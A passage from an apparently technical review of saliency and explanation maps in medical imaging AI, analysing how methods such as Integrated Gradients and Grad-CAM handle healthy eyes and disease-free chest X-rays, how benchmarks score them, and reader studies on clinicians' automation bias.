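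Readers got faster with practice in all three conditions, most sharply with the heatmap. Van Craenendonck and colleagues also report that the overcalling of healthy eyes faded as readers learned to use the heatmaps. This is encouraging, but the account is second-hand and gives no numbers. If a reader's images were split evenly among the conditions, about 600 would have had a heatmap, and about 420 of those would have shown healthy eyes. A doctor who opens four heatmaps a week would need about three years to see 600.

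We also don't know what the readers learned. They may have worked out what a highlight on a healthy retina means, or stopped paying attention to highlights. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* mentions an option to switch the assistance off. Readers who ignored the map would make fewer mistakes on healthy eyes but lose its help with the overlooked laser scars.

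### What a map for "no retinopathy" can mark

To see why a healthy eye would light up at all, we need the formula for Integrated Gradients. Let $F$ be the model's score for one grade, $x$ the photograph and $x'$ the baseline, usually a black image. The contribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages the score's sensitivity to the pixel over the steps from black ($\alpha = 0$) to the full photograph ($\alpha = 1$). The factor in front multiplies this average by the pixel's total change. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough.

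The rule that the contributions add up to the difference between the two images' scores is called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

It holds whatever the photograph contains. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total, and adding steps if it is off.

A diseased eye has lesions for the method to mark. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the contributions cluster on a few spots that seem to be lesions. They are positive around the edge of each spot and negative inside it.

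If the model gives a healthy eye a probability of 0.95 for "no retinopathy" and gives the black image 0.05, the method has to assign the pixels contributions that total 0.90. The eye has no lesions, so the positive contributions must go to normal vessels, the optic disc, the background of the retina or the edge of the photograph. The black image could also score 0.95, since it has no lesions either. The total would then be zero, and the map could be blank or a mixture of positive and negative contributions that cancel out.

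Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline with a score near zero. This makes sense for "cat" or "fireboat", because a black image contains neither. With such a baseline, the map for "no retinopathy" attributes almost the whole score to normal tissue, although the real reason for the grade is that nothing is wrong anywhere.

If the five grades are probabilities that add up to 1, their sum never changes, so its gradient is zero and each pixel's contributions to the five grades must cancel out. A pixel that contributes +0.02 to "no retinopathy" contributes a total of -0.02 to the four grades of disease. The brightest pixels on a map for "no retinopathy" are therefore the strongest evidence against disease, and a reader who takes brightness as a warning will mistake them for signs of disease.

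In a healthy eye, a highlight on a map for "mild" would be a false saliency response in the strict sense, but a highlight on a map for "no retinopathy" isn't, because the eye has no retinopathy. The reader can make the same mistake with either map, but a developer would have to fix them differently. Suppressing the map for "no retinopathy" would help, whereas doctors sometimes need the map for "mild".

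Sayres and Krause describe the maps shown to the ten ophthalmologists as heatmaps of the regions that "most strongly drove" the model's predictions, and Rahimy describes them similarly. The natural reading is that each map explained the grade with the highest score, which would be "no retinopathy" for every healthy eye that the model graded correctly. But neither they nor the abstract name the grade, so it is not established which of these maps the ophthalmologists saw.

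### How the display chooses what lights up

*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a separate paper by members of the same team, examines the last step, turning numbers into colours. It starts with a simple display that normalises each image separately and makes a pixel's brightness proportional to its contribution. A few pixels have far larger contributions than the rest, so viewers can make out only about 500 of the million pixels in a typical image. In a photograph of an eye with severe retinopathy, this display left out many microaneurysms and haemorrhages.

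They remedy this by clipping the values. The software ranks the contributions within each image, sets those below the 30th percentile to zero and lowers those above the 95th percentile to the value at that percentile. Many more lesions then become visible.

A percentile is a position in a ranking, so it doesn't show how large the values are. In almost any image, about 5% of the pixels lie above the 95th percentile and reach full brightness, or about 52,000 pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 image. The map of a healthy eye therefore has as many full-brightness pixels as that of a diseased eye, even if its contributions are a thousand times smaller.

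Five ophthalmologists compared the two displays on 87 retinal images, with two of the five judging each image. They preferred the simple display about two to one. Their usual complaint about the clipped display was that it marked irrelevant features, while the simple one more often missed important features. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues conclude that they had probably clipped too aggressively, and suggest giving doctors a slider. The test measured which display the doctors preferred, not how accurately they graded the images, and the results don't separate healthy from diseased eyes.

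The doctors also preferred outlines to the clipped display, again by about two to one, on 51 images. To draw outlines, the software groups neighbouring highlighted pixels into regions, ranks the regions by their total contribution, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. Outlines leave the retina underneath visible, which helps a doctor who wants to check it. But because the software keeps a fixed number of regions, it will outline regions in a healthy eye too.

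In their example, the clipped map highlights a notch at the edge of the photograph. The notch is not a sign of retinopathy, and the display did not cause the highlight. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues suspect that some makes of camera took more pictures of certain grades of disease, so the model learned to use the notch as a clue. A healthy patient photographed with such a camera could get a highlight there as well.

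It is unclear whether these 52,000 bright pixels caused the overcalling in the reader study. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues cite that study without saying that it used the clipped display, and its abstract doesn't describe the colour scale. They recommend printing the name of the explained grade and its score on every map. With those labels, the ophthalmologists would have known whether they were looking at evidence for or against disease.

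### A similar result in Mexico

The reader study used ten readers, one model from 2018 and one set of screening images. A newer model would presumably assign fewer wrong grades to healthy eyes, but its heatmaps would still highlight some part of the image when it correctly graded an eye "no retinopathy". Heatmaps are also imperfect for diseased eyes. Van Craenendonck and colleagues divided photographs of diseased eyes into 100 squares and compared the 15 squares ranked highest by a heatmap with the 15 that contained most of the lesions marked by experts. The average overlap was 51% for the best of 30 combinations of model and method.

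No exact replication has been found. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, used three similar conditions, but the maps in their study are built into the model.

The closest study to this topic is *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System* (Noriega, Meizner and colleagues, 2021). Seventeen ophthalmologists training as retina specialists at a Mexican hospital judged whether patients needed referral for moderate or worse retinopathy. Each graded 15 images alone, 15 with an AI model's answer, and 15 with the answer plus a confidence bar and a heatmap.

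| | Alone | Model's answer | Answer, confidence bar and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.3% | 93.3% | 91.5% |
| Specificity | 86.8% | 89.3% | 79% |

Of the 50 images that did not call for a referral, 49 showed no retinopathy, so specificity is almost the same as accuracy on healthy eyes. With the heatmap and the confidence bar, the doctors wanted to refer about 21% of these patients, roughly twice as many as with the answer alone. Unlike these false alarms, most of the extra errors in the earlier study apparently did not reach the threshold for referral.

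Noriega and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through the network layer by layer. Unlike the maps of Sayres and colleagues, these always explained the "referable" output, so any visible highlight on a healthy eye was a false saliency response in the strict sense.

The 79% comes from only about 136 readings, and Noriega and colleagues give no significance test for the drop. The doctors always worked alone first, so practice could have affected the comparison with unassisted grading. Practice can't easily explain the gap between the two assisted conditions, which alternated at random. The confidence bar might explain that gap, since the doctors never saw the heatmap without it, and some of them called the bar confusing but found the heatmaps useful.

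## Chest X-ray benchmarks and how they treat absent findings

Most research on explanation maps compares the map with an outline that an expert has drawn around the disease, rather than measuring doctors' mistakes as the retina studies did. These comparisons often use chest X-rays because several public collections include such outlines. An X-ray without the finding has no outline, so researchers have to decide whether and how to score its map. That decision largely determines whether false highlights can affect a method's score.

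### Overlap when there is no disease

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. If $A$ is the set of pixels that the map marks and $B$ is the set inside the expert's outline, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the map marks 300 pixels, the radiologist outlined 200, and 100 belong to both. The union has 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. Identical regions score 1, and regions that do not overlap score 0.

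On an X-ray without the finding, $B$ is empty, so any map that marks pixels scores 0, no matter how many it marks. A map that marks 3 pixels gets 0/3, and one that marks 300 gets 0/300. The ideal map marks nothing and gets 0/0, which is undefined.

How a benchmark treats X-rays without the finding can matter more than the quality of the maps. Suppose two programs are tested on 100 X-rays, of which 10 show a pneumothorax. Both average an IoU of 0.30 on those 10, but program A also marks a region on each of the other 90, while program B leaves them blank.

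| Treatment of the 90 X-rays without the finding | Average IoU, program A | Average IoU, program B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| False region scores 0, blank map left out | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| False region scores 0, blank map scores 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| False region scores 0, blank map scores 1 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Two of these rules give the same score to a program that produces a false highlight for every healthy patient and a program that produces none. Scoring blank maps as 1 separates the programs, but the resulting 0.93 is a poor measure of how well program B locates a pneumothorax.

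### Seven methods against radiologists

Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on networks trained with CheXpert. Two radiologists outlined ten findings wherever they were present in a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark for the maps. The researchers scored the maps by IoU and by hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest pixel lies inside the outline. To measure the human hit rate, the three benchmark radiologists each marked the single most representative point.

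Grad-CAM with a DenseNet generally did best, but its average IoU was 24.0% below the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.2–29.6) and its hit rate was 29.4% below theirs (23.1–35.5). The maps did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. For lung lesions, the hit rate was 65.9% below the radiologists'. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists' IoU on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus), but it never significantly beat their hit rate.

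The network detected support devices, such as chest tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly. Its AUROC was 0.969, which means that it scored a random X-ray with a device above a random one without in about 97% of comparisons. Yet the brightest pixel on the map lay on a device in only 35.5% of cases. So even if a network relies on a chest drain, as in the earlier example, a reader may not see red along the tube. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the mapping method was at fault.

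IoU needs a region with a definite edge, and a heatmap fades gradually. Saporta and colleagues turned each map into a region with Otsu's method, which looks for the cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. For every possible cut-off, it calculates

$$\sigma^2 = w_0 w_1 (\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the cut-off and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average values. The cut-off with the highest result wins. For a map of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 1, a cut-off between 0.1 and 0.8 gives 0.161. The two alternatives give 0.056 and 0.089, so the method marks the two brightest pixels.

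If a map contains at least two different values, some cut-off splits it into two groups with different averages, and the formula gives a positive number. Otsu's method therefore draws a region on every map that is not perfectly uniform. Dividing all six values by 1,000 would shrink every result by the same factor, so the method would mark the same pixels. It would draw a region on a healthy patient's faint map even without the rescaling the researchers applied. They also tried choosing the cut-off that worked best on a separate set of images, but any cut-off below 1 still marks at least the brightest pixel of a healthy patient's rescaled map.

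The software made ten maps for each X-ray, one per finding whether or not the finding was present, for a total of 6,680 across the test set. The main results use only cases that had both an expert outline and a region from the map. Saporta and colleagues explain that they did not want to penalise a mapping method for the network's classification errors. This is a fair way to compare methods on diseased patients, but a false highlight on a healthy chest cannot lower the score, as in the first row of the table above.

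Another reason they give for leaving X-rays without the finding out of the hit rate is that these would always count as misses, since every map has a brightest pixel, whatever probability the network gave the finding. A radiologist who opens a healthy patient's map still sees that pixel.

A supplementary analysis did include absent findings. The researchers blanked the map whenever the network's probability fell below a cut-off, chosen for each finding to maximize the average IoU on the validation images. A false positive then scores 0. The analysis seems to leave out correct negatives with blank maps, because it has 2,365 entries for the full dataset across all ten findings, about a third of the 6,680. If so, the scoring matches the second row of the table. Both false regions and misplaced regions on diseased X-rays lower the average, so it does not show how many patients received a false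 highlight.

The same blanking rule partly explains another of the study's results, that maps localise better when the network is more confident. Across all ten findings, the correlation between probability and IoU was 0.285, but when the network gives a diseased X-ray a low probability, the software blanks the map and the IoU is automatically 0. In the hit-rate analysis, which used only X-rays with the finding, higher confidence was associated with better localisation for four of the ten findings. This is weaker support than the overall correlation for the suggestion that maps are safer to use when the network confidently reports disease.

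Saporta and colleagues also calculated specificity pixel by pixel over all X-rays, as the share of disease-free pixels that the map left unmarked. This measure includes X-rays without the finding, but it can be very high even when the maps are useless for them. If a false patch covered 5% of every X-ray without the finding, the specificity on those X-rays would be 95%, even though every one of them had a false highlight.

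### Scrambling the network

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied four kinds of test to eight saliency methods, using one collection of X-rays for pneumothorax and another for pneumonia. None of the methods passed all the tests.

The localisation test treated every pixel as a small diagnostic test. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the expert's region, and recall is the share of the expert's region that the map marks. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two over all possible cut-offs, and a perfect map scores 1.

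| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best explanation method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on the experts' regions | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI is a variant of Integrated Gradients that ranks whole regions instead of single pixels. The "average" in the second row is a single picture, made by averaging the experts' regions from the training and validation images, that is used for every patient. It outscored seven of the eight methods on pneumonia, and only XRAI was significantly better than it on pneumothorax.

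That picture marks the same part of the chest in everybody, including people with healthy lungs, and the localisation score does not penalise it for this. On an X-ray without the finding, recall is 0/0, so the precision-recall curve is undefined. The pneumothorax test set had 1,068 X-rays, 822 of them without pneumothorax, and the pneumonia test set had 1,486, 885 of them without pneumonia. Arun and colleagues give no separate result for either group. They chose precision and recall because neither counts true negatives, which are so numerous among pixels that counting them would give almost any map a high score. This makes sense for finding a small lesion, but it means the score cannot reward a map for staying blank.

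*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) uses a related control that changes only the position of the model's predicted box. Any score that remains after the move cannot come from locating the patient's disease. According to the paper, this control is standard for everyday photographs, but no known chest X-ray study reports it. Like the average-picture control, it exposes a weak localisation score but does not test healthy chests, because scoring the moved box requires a region marked by an expert.

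The weight-randomisation test checks whether a map depends on anything the network has learned. Arun and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, until the network classified no better than chance. Then they measured how similar the new map was to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. A method passed if this similarity was lower than the average for 50 randomly chosen pairs of maps from the trained network.

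The test detects methods that mainly trace edges. The ribs and heart border have the same edges whether or not the network is trained, so a map that traces them looks anatomical and hardly changes when the network's weights are scrambled.

| | Pneumothorax: similarity (pass mark) | Pneumonia: similarity (pass mark) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass |
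| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail |

Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI, the best at localisation, failed on both, as did Integrated Gradients, the method behind the heatmaps in Sayres and colleagues' reader study. Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax by only 0.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

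A pass only means that the map changed when the network was scrambled. On a healthy X-ray, the trained network's map might show a red patch at the base of the left lung, and the scrambled network's map might show one at the top of the right lung. The method passes because the maps differ, even though both patches are false. If both maps were blank, their similarity would be 1, and that X-ray would count against the method.

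The two remaining tests have the same gap. Arun and colleagues tested repeatability by comparing maps from two separately trained copies of one network, and reproducibility by comparing maps from two different types of network. XRAI was the most consistent method on pneumothorax, with similarities of 0.643 for repeatability and 0.487 for reproducibility. But if two networks have learned the same shortcut, their maps can closely match while highlighting a patch of healthy lung.

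For comparison, two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax reached a similarity of 0.976. X-rays with no pneumothorax, which made up 77% of the test set, may explain part of that figure. If the average includes them, two networks that both leave such an X-ray blank count as agreeing perfectly. Arun and colleagues recommend networks trained to outline disease whenever the purpose is to locate it.

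### Real disease under the wrong name

Reviewers assessing a product before a hospital adopts it often check whether the coloured overlay falls on something abnormal. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined how useful that check is. They used VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which several radiologists independently drew boxes around 14 findings, and kept the regions on which at least two of three readers agreed. From a subset of 15,000 X-rays, they produced 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps with three networks.

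Some of these maps came from false positives in which the network named one finding on an X-ray that showed another. For these, the researchers compared the attribution inside the experts' boxes with an analytic null, a value calculated by formula for a map unrelated to the disease. The abstract does not give the formula, but the simplest version is the share of attribution that an evenly coloured map would put inside the boxes. The attribution exceeded the null by 9.8% (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶), which is modest but very unlikely to be chance.

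These overlays tended to mark real disease but give it the wrong label. For example, a map for pneumonia might cover a tumour. This is a false saliency response because the patient does not have pneumonia, but a reviewer who checks the location will find an abnormality and may approve the prediction. The highlight could help a radiologist who had overlooked the tumour, but it could also lead one who trusts the label to treat the patient for pneumonia.

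Low overlap does not show that a prediction is wrong, either. Even for correct predictions, the best of the three networks put only about 15% of its attribution inside the boxes. The maps also sometimes marked disease that the network had failed to report. For one network, a transformer called Swin-B, this happened in 51.4% of its misses, including every enlarged heart it missed. The hearts are weak evidence, because a map can easily overlap such a large, central target by accident.

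Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a map and an expert's box should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis. Their result supports this for patients with some disease, but it does not extend directly to healthy patients, whose X-rays have no boxes.

The audit also covers fewer findings than the collection. It includes maps only for the network's top prediction on each X-ray, and this rule excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. The audit therefore does not cover the drain shortcut or the maps that a radiologist calls up from a menu for a finding the network has not predicted. One of the three networks, the DenseNet, also narrowly failed the weight randomisation test, with a correlation of 0.512 between its maps before and after randomisation.

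### Using the map as an error alarm

Maps of correct predictions could be better on average than maps of wrong ones, even if the latter often mark real disease. Software could then use the difference to warn of likely errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this with a DenseNet and a transformer in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained both models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and evaluated them on other NIH X-rays, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR.

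Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for every pair of an X-ray and a finding, and in about 94% of them the finding was absent. Chapagai and colleagues could include these cases because their measure does not need a box drawn by an expert. It divides the share of a map's attribution that falls on the chest by the chest's share of the image, so an evenly coloured map scores 1 and a map concentrated on the chest scores more. However, the measure ignores how strong the attribution is, so a faint map and a strong map with the same shape get the same score.

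The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct report scored above a randomly chosen false one, among the findings that the DenseNet reported as present. Guessing would give 0.5. The right-hand column scores each report by the distance between the network's output and its cut-off instead of by the map.

| | Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | Distance from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
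| CheXpert | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The map contained useful information about errors only on VinDr-CXR, which comes from Vietnamese hospitals, and even there the network's own score was better. Much of the improvement on VinDr-CXR came from a different mix of findings. For individual findings, the typical value there was 0.53.

On VinDr-CXR, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive reports were false. Keeping only the half with scores furthest from the cut-off reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. On the NIH data, keeping the half with the most concentrated maps slightly raised the share of false reports, from 63.6% to 64.8%. An alarm that combined the map with the network's confidence and was tuned on the NIH data therefore worked less well on VinDr-CXR than one that ignored the map.

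Some of the NIH figures depend on doubtful labels, which come from radiology reports, as CheXNet's do. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* cites a radiologist review of about 700 images from the NIH collection and one other. Labels marking a finding as present were correct less often than stated in the collections' documentation, mostly by 10 to 30 percentage points. Some X-rays labeled as diseased therefore don't visibly show the disease, and a false highlight on them would be counted as correct. The VinDr-CXR test labels, which are based on the consensus of five radiologists, are a better basis for calling a finding absent.

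The published counts imply that the DenseNet wrongly reported about 13,600 absent findings and correctly rejected about 272,000, twenty times as many. Among the findings it did not report, the maps of missed disease were usually more concentrated on the chest than the maps of correct negatives. In random pairs with one map of each kind, this held 65% of the time at the NIH and 78% on VinDr-CXR. A concentrated map beside the word "absent" can therefore hint at missed disease, but the distance between the model's score and the cut-off is a more reliable sign.

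A DenseNet's map is unlikely to add much information to the score, because the cells of the unprocessed map add up to that score, apart from a constant, as the chapter on CT scans showed. Chapagai and colleagues describe the map as an exact rearrangement of the score, so it is not independent evidence about the decision. Both of their networks easily passed the weight randomisation test, with average correlations of 0.030 and -0.125 when the researchers scrambled only the final layer. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, but they still did not show which decisions were wrong.

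The study also shows a problem with withholding a map when the network's output is "absent". The cut-offs from the NIH did not suit the other hospitals. On CheXpert X-rays, the DenseNet still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs (edema) well above those without, but it reported only 0.8% of the edema cases, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. A program that withheld maps this way would show few false highlights for edema but also almost no true ones. A hospital would first need to set the cut-offs using its own patients' X-rays.

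### Rescaling every map before scoring it

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods on three types of network, using everyday photographs and ten medical image collections, including retinal scans, skin lesions and CT images. No method was consistently best. Grad-CAM, for instance, ranked first overall on one network and fourth on another.

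The benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues scores only images that the network classified correctly, so it excludes false positives. They also left out both chest X-ray collections in the dataset family they drew on, citing severe class imbalance, which led to degenerate predictions in one of them. They acknowledge that explanations of incorrect predictions matter in the clinic and need further study.

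They also rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which removes the difference between a strong map and a faint one. This doesn't affect some of their six measures. Two of them, for example, reveal or delete pixels in order of importance and record how the network's confidence changes, and rescaling doesn't change that order.

Rescaling a map affects its infidelity, which measures how well the map predicts the size of a change in the network's output. The measure changes the image slightly, multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's value on the map, and compares the sum of these products with the actual change in output. For example, suppose a pixel is nearly irrelevant, and the output rises by only 0.002 per unit of its brightness. Dimming the pixel by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.0002, which an unscaled gradient map predicts exactly. But if this pixel is the brightest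 on the map, rescaling gives it a value of 1, and the predicted drop becomes 0.1, which is 500 times too large.

Without rescaling, a method could have scored well on infidelity by giving a faint map when little in the image affected the output. Rescaling makes that faint map stronger, which worsens the method's score. Infidelity values were tightly clustered across the eleven methods, and Kowsar and colleagues conclude that the methods differ mainly in how stable their maps are when the image changes slightly. Rescaling may have contributed to that clustering, since it removes differences in strength between the maps before infidelity is calculated.

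## Reader studies in which the AI is wrong about a chest X-ray

Defenders of explanation maps usually argue that a map lets the clinician catch the model's mistakes. For example, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) write in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* that a radiologist can confidently reject a pneumothorax report based only on a chest tube. This argument depends on readers checking whether a highlight makes sense before they believe it.

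A highlight could also make a reader more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, because it draws the eye to one part of the image, where a reader looking for pneumonia can often find some greyness that fits. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* lists similar biases from earlier experiments. People tended to assume that the AI was right when its map highlighted something informative, and they sometimes missed features that the map left out. In one experiment, maps made people agree more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

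The AI's output can also mislead a reader without an explanation map. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review's clearest estimate of the effect comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

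With effects that large, researchers can't determine whether the wrong output or the map misled the reader if an experiment always shows the two together. They have to show the same wrong output with and without the map to measure what the map adds, and show a false highlight beside a correct output of "absent" to find out whether the highlight does harm by itself.

### A pneumonia model that predicted age

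Jabbour and colleagues published an unusually direct test of the defence in *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician received nine cases with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and X-rays. They judged the first two without AI, the next six with it, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heatmap along with the AI's rating.

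The researchers deliberately made some of the models bad. They trained one network to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia model, so it gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its maps highlighted signs of age that are irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density. The table shows how the models changed the clinicians' accuracy from a baseline of 73%.

| | Output alone | Output and heatmap |
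|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | -11.3 points | about -9 points |

The heatmap restored about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians had lost with the biased model. Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement of 2.3 points was not statistically significant. For one patient without pneumonia, the map clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

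Sarah Jabbour, the first author, says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The clinician has to know that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs and also realise that the colour marks the evidence for the score, so colour on the bones means the score has no good evidence behind it. A clinician who thinks the map is only approximate could dismiss the odd location and still accept the diagnosis.

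This is strong evidence against the defence, because the highlights were about as implausible as possible and the two groups differed only in whether they saw them. However, the clinicians were not specialist radiologists, and with only six AI cases each, they had little opportunity to notice that the highlights kept falling on bone. The published accuracy figures also combine three diagnoses, so they don't show how many of the extra errors were diagnoses of a disease the patient did not have.

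### Good and poor explanations for right and wrong advice

A map can be poor even when the AI is right, which makes an implausible highlight harder to interpret. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied wrong advice and poor explanations together. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, and with both.

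The advice always named a single finding, such as "pneumonia", and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The researchers selected the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time. When it was wrong, the X-ray did not show the named finding, so any highlight was a false saliency response. If the wrong cases were spread evenly over the conditions, participants made about 510 readings in which wrong advice came with a map and no text.

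A network generated the text explanations. It was trained on sentences from radiology reports that link a finding to its evidence, including its location and size. Three radiologists judged whether the advice was right and separately rated, from 1 to 7, how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. Kayser and colleagues counted an explanation as good if its rating was at or above the median.

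By this definition, an explanation can be good even when the AI's advice is wrong. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs, but the radiologists rated the explanation highly. Many of the maps in Zain and colleagues' audit marked a real abnormality under the wrong name, and a map like that could also be rated highly.

| Advice | Explanation | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
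| Wrong | Poor | Among participants who rejected the advice, poorer maps got higher ratings for usefulness |
| Wrong | Good | Text made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than advice alone did |
| Right | Poor | Participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a map, and 5.7 points more accurate with text than with both |
| Right | Good | Participants were most likely to call the finding "definitely present" |

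The top row supports the defence of maps. Kayser and colleagues conclude that an incoherent map can help people notice a false prediction. When the advice is right, however, such a map can lead a reader to abandon a correct diagnosis. Text explanations were less likely to have this effect because participants tended to agree with them whether they were good or poor.

To see the overall effect of explanation quality, Kayser and colleagues grouped the cases by whether the explanation matched the advice, meaning that a good explanation came with right advice or a poor one with wrong advice. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with advice alone. Two of the values were calculated by subtraction.

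| | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Map | about +1.8 points | -4.9 points |
| Text | about -0.8 points | no clear effect |
| Map and text | +6.3 points | -3.9 points |

The drop of 3.9 points was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the paper gives the gain as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another. Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly, because gains in some cases cancelled losses in others. A radiologist who sees a map mark a collarbone in red doesn't know whether the AI's advice is wrong or only the map is, and so can't use maps only where they help.

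When the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. Adding a map therefore reduced over-reliance on text, but Kayser and colleagues report no similar gain in accuracy for maps over advice without any explanation.

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone and 63.8% of the time on average in the other conditions. Neither figure is high for an AI that was right in 70% of cases, but too much of the agreement was in cases where the AI was wrong.

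On average, the participants nevertheless liked the text best and the map least, even less than no explanation. They thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent language from AI could worsen automation bias, but says the studies it found had not tested this directly. Kayser and colleagues' result is some evidence for this concern.

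Participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, and a map added 3.6 seconds. They took no longer over poor explanations than over good ones. If they were stopping to question implausible highlights, we might expect the poor explanations to take them longer.

Kayser and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out chance results. They made many comparisons, and some of the effects are no longer significant after correcting for this. The benefit of combining a map with text when explanation and advice matched remained significant. Every condition included the AI, so the study shows what a map or text added to wrong advice, but not how much harm the advice did.

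### Fifty X-rays without a pneumothorax

Wollek and colleagues showed 160 chest X-rays to three readers, one experienced radiologist and two trainees. The readers first saw each X-ray with the model's pneumothorax score and gave an answer. Then they saw an explanation map and answered again. Of the 160 X-rays, 50 showed no pneumothorax, and the model had wrongly reported one on 30 of these.

Grad-CAM produced half of the maps made by the model's own explanation methods. The other half came from a method for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and calculate weights for how much each patch should influence the others. The method combines these weights into a map.

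| | Readings | Correct before the map | Correct after the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 330 | 211 (64%) | 216 (65%) |
| Absent, model wrongly positive | 90 | 70 (78%) | 70 (78%) |
| Absent, model correctly negative | 60 | 56 (93%) | 56 (93%) |

The two bottom rows combined give the published specificity of 84%, both before and after readers saw the map. The paper reports the bottom row separately, and subtracting it from the combined figures gives the middle row.

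The middle row tests the defence that maps expose the model's errors. The readers had wrongly accepted a pneumothorax in 20 readings before they saw the maps, and the total was still 20 with them. This was even though both kinds of map often highlighted chest tubes, which the readers later said had helped them understand the model's weaknesses. They rated the map as useful in 31 of the 90 readings, more often for the transformer method (19 of 45) than for Grad-CAM (12 of 45). Perhaps the maps mostly confirmed doubts in cases that the readers had already got right.

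In the bottom row, the model had correctly rejected a pneumothorax, so readers saw a pneumothorax map without a false report. They made four mistakes before seeing the map and four after. This is mildly reassuring for healthy patients because it suggests that a false highlight does little harm when the score beside it is low.

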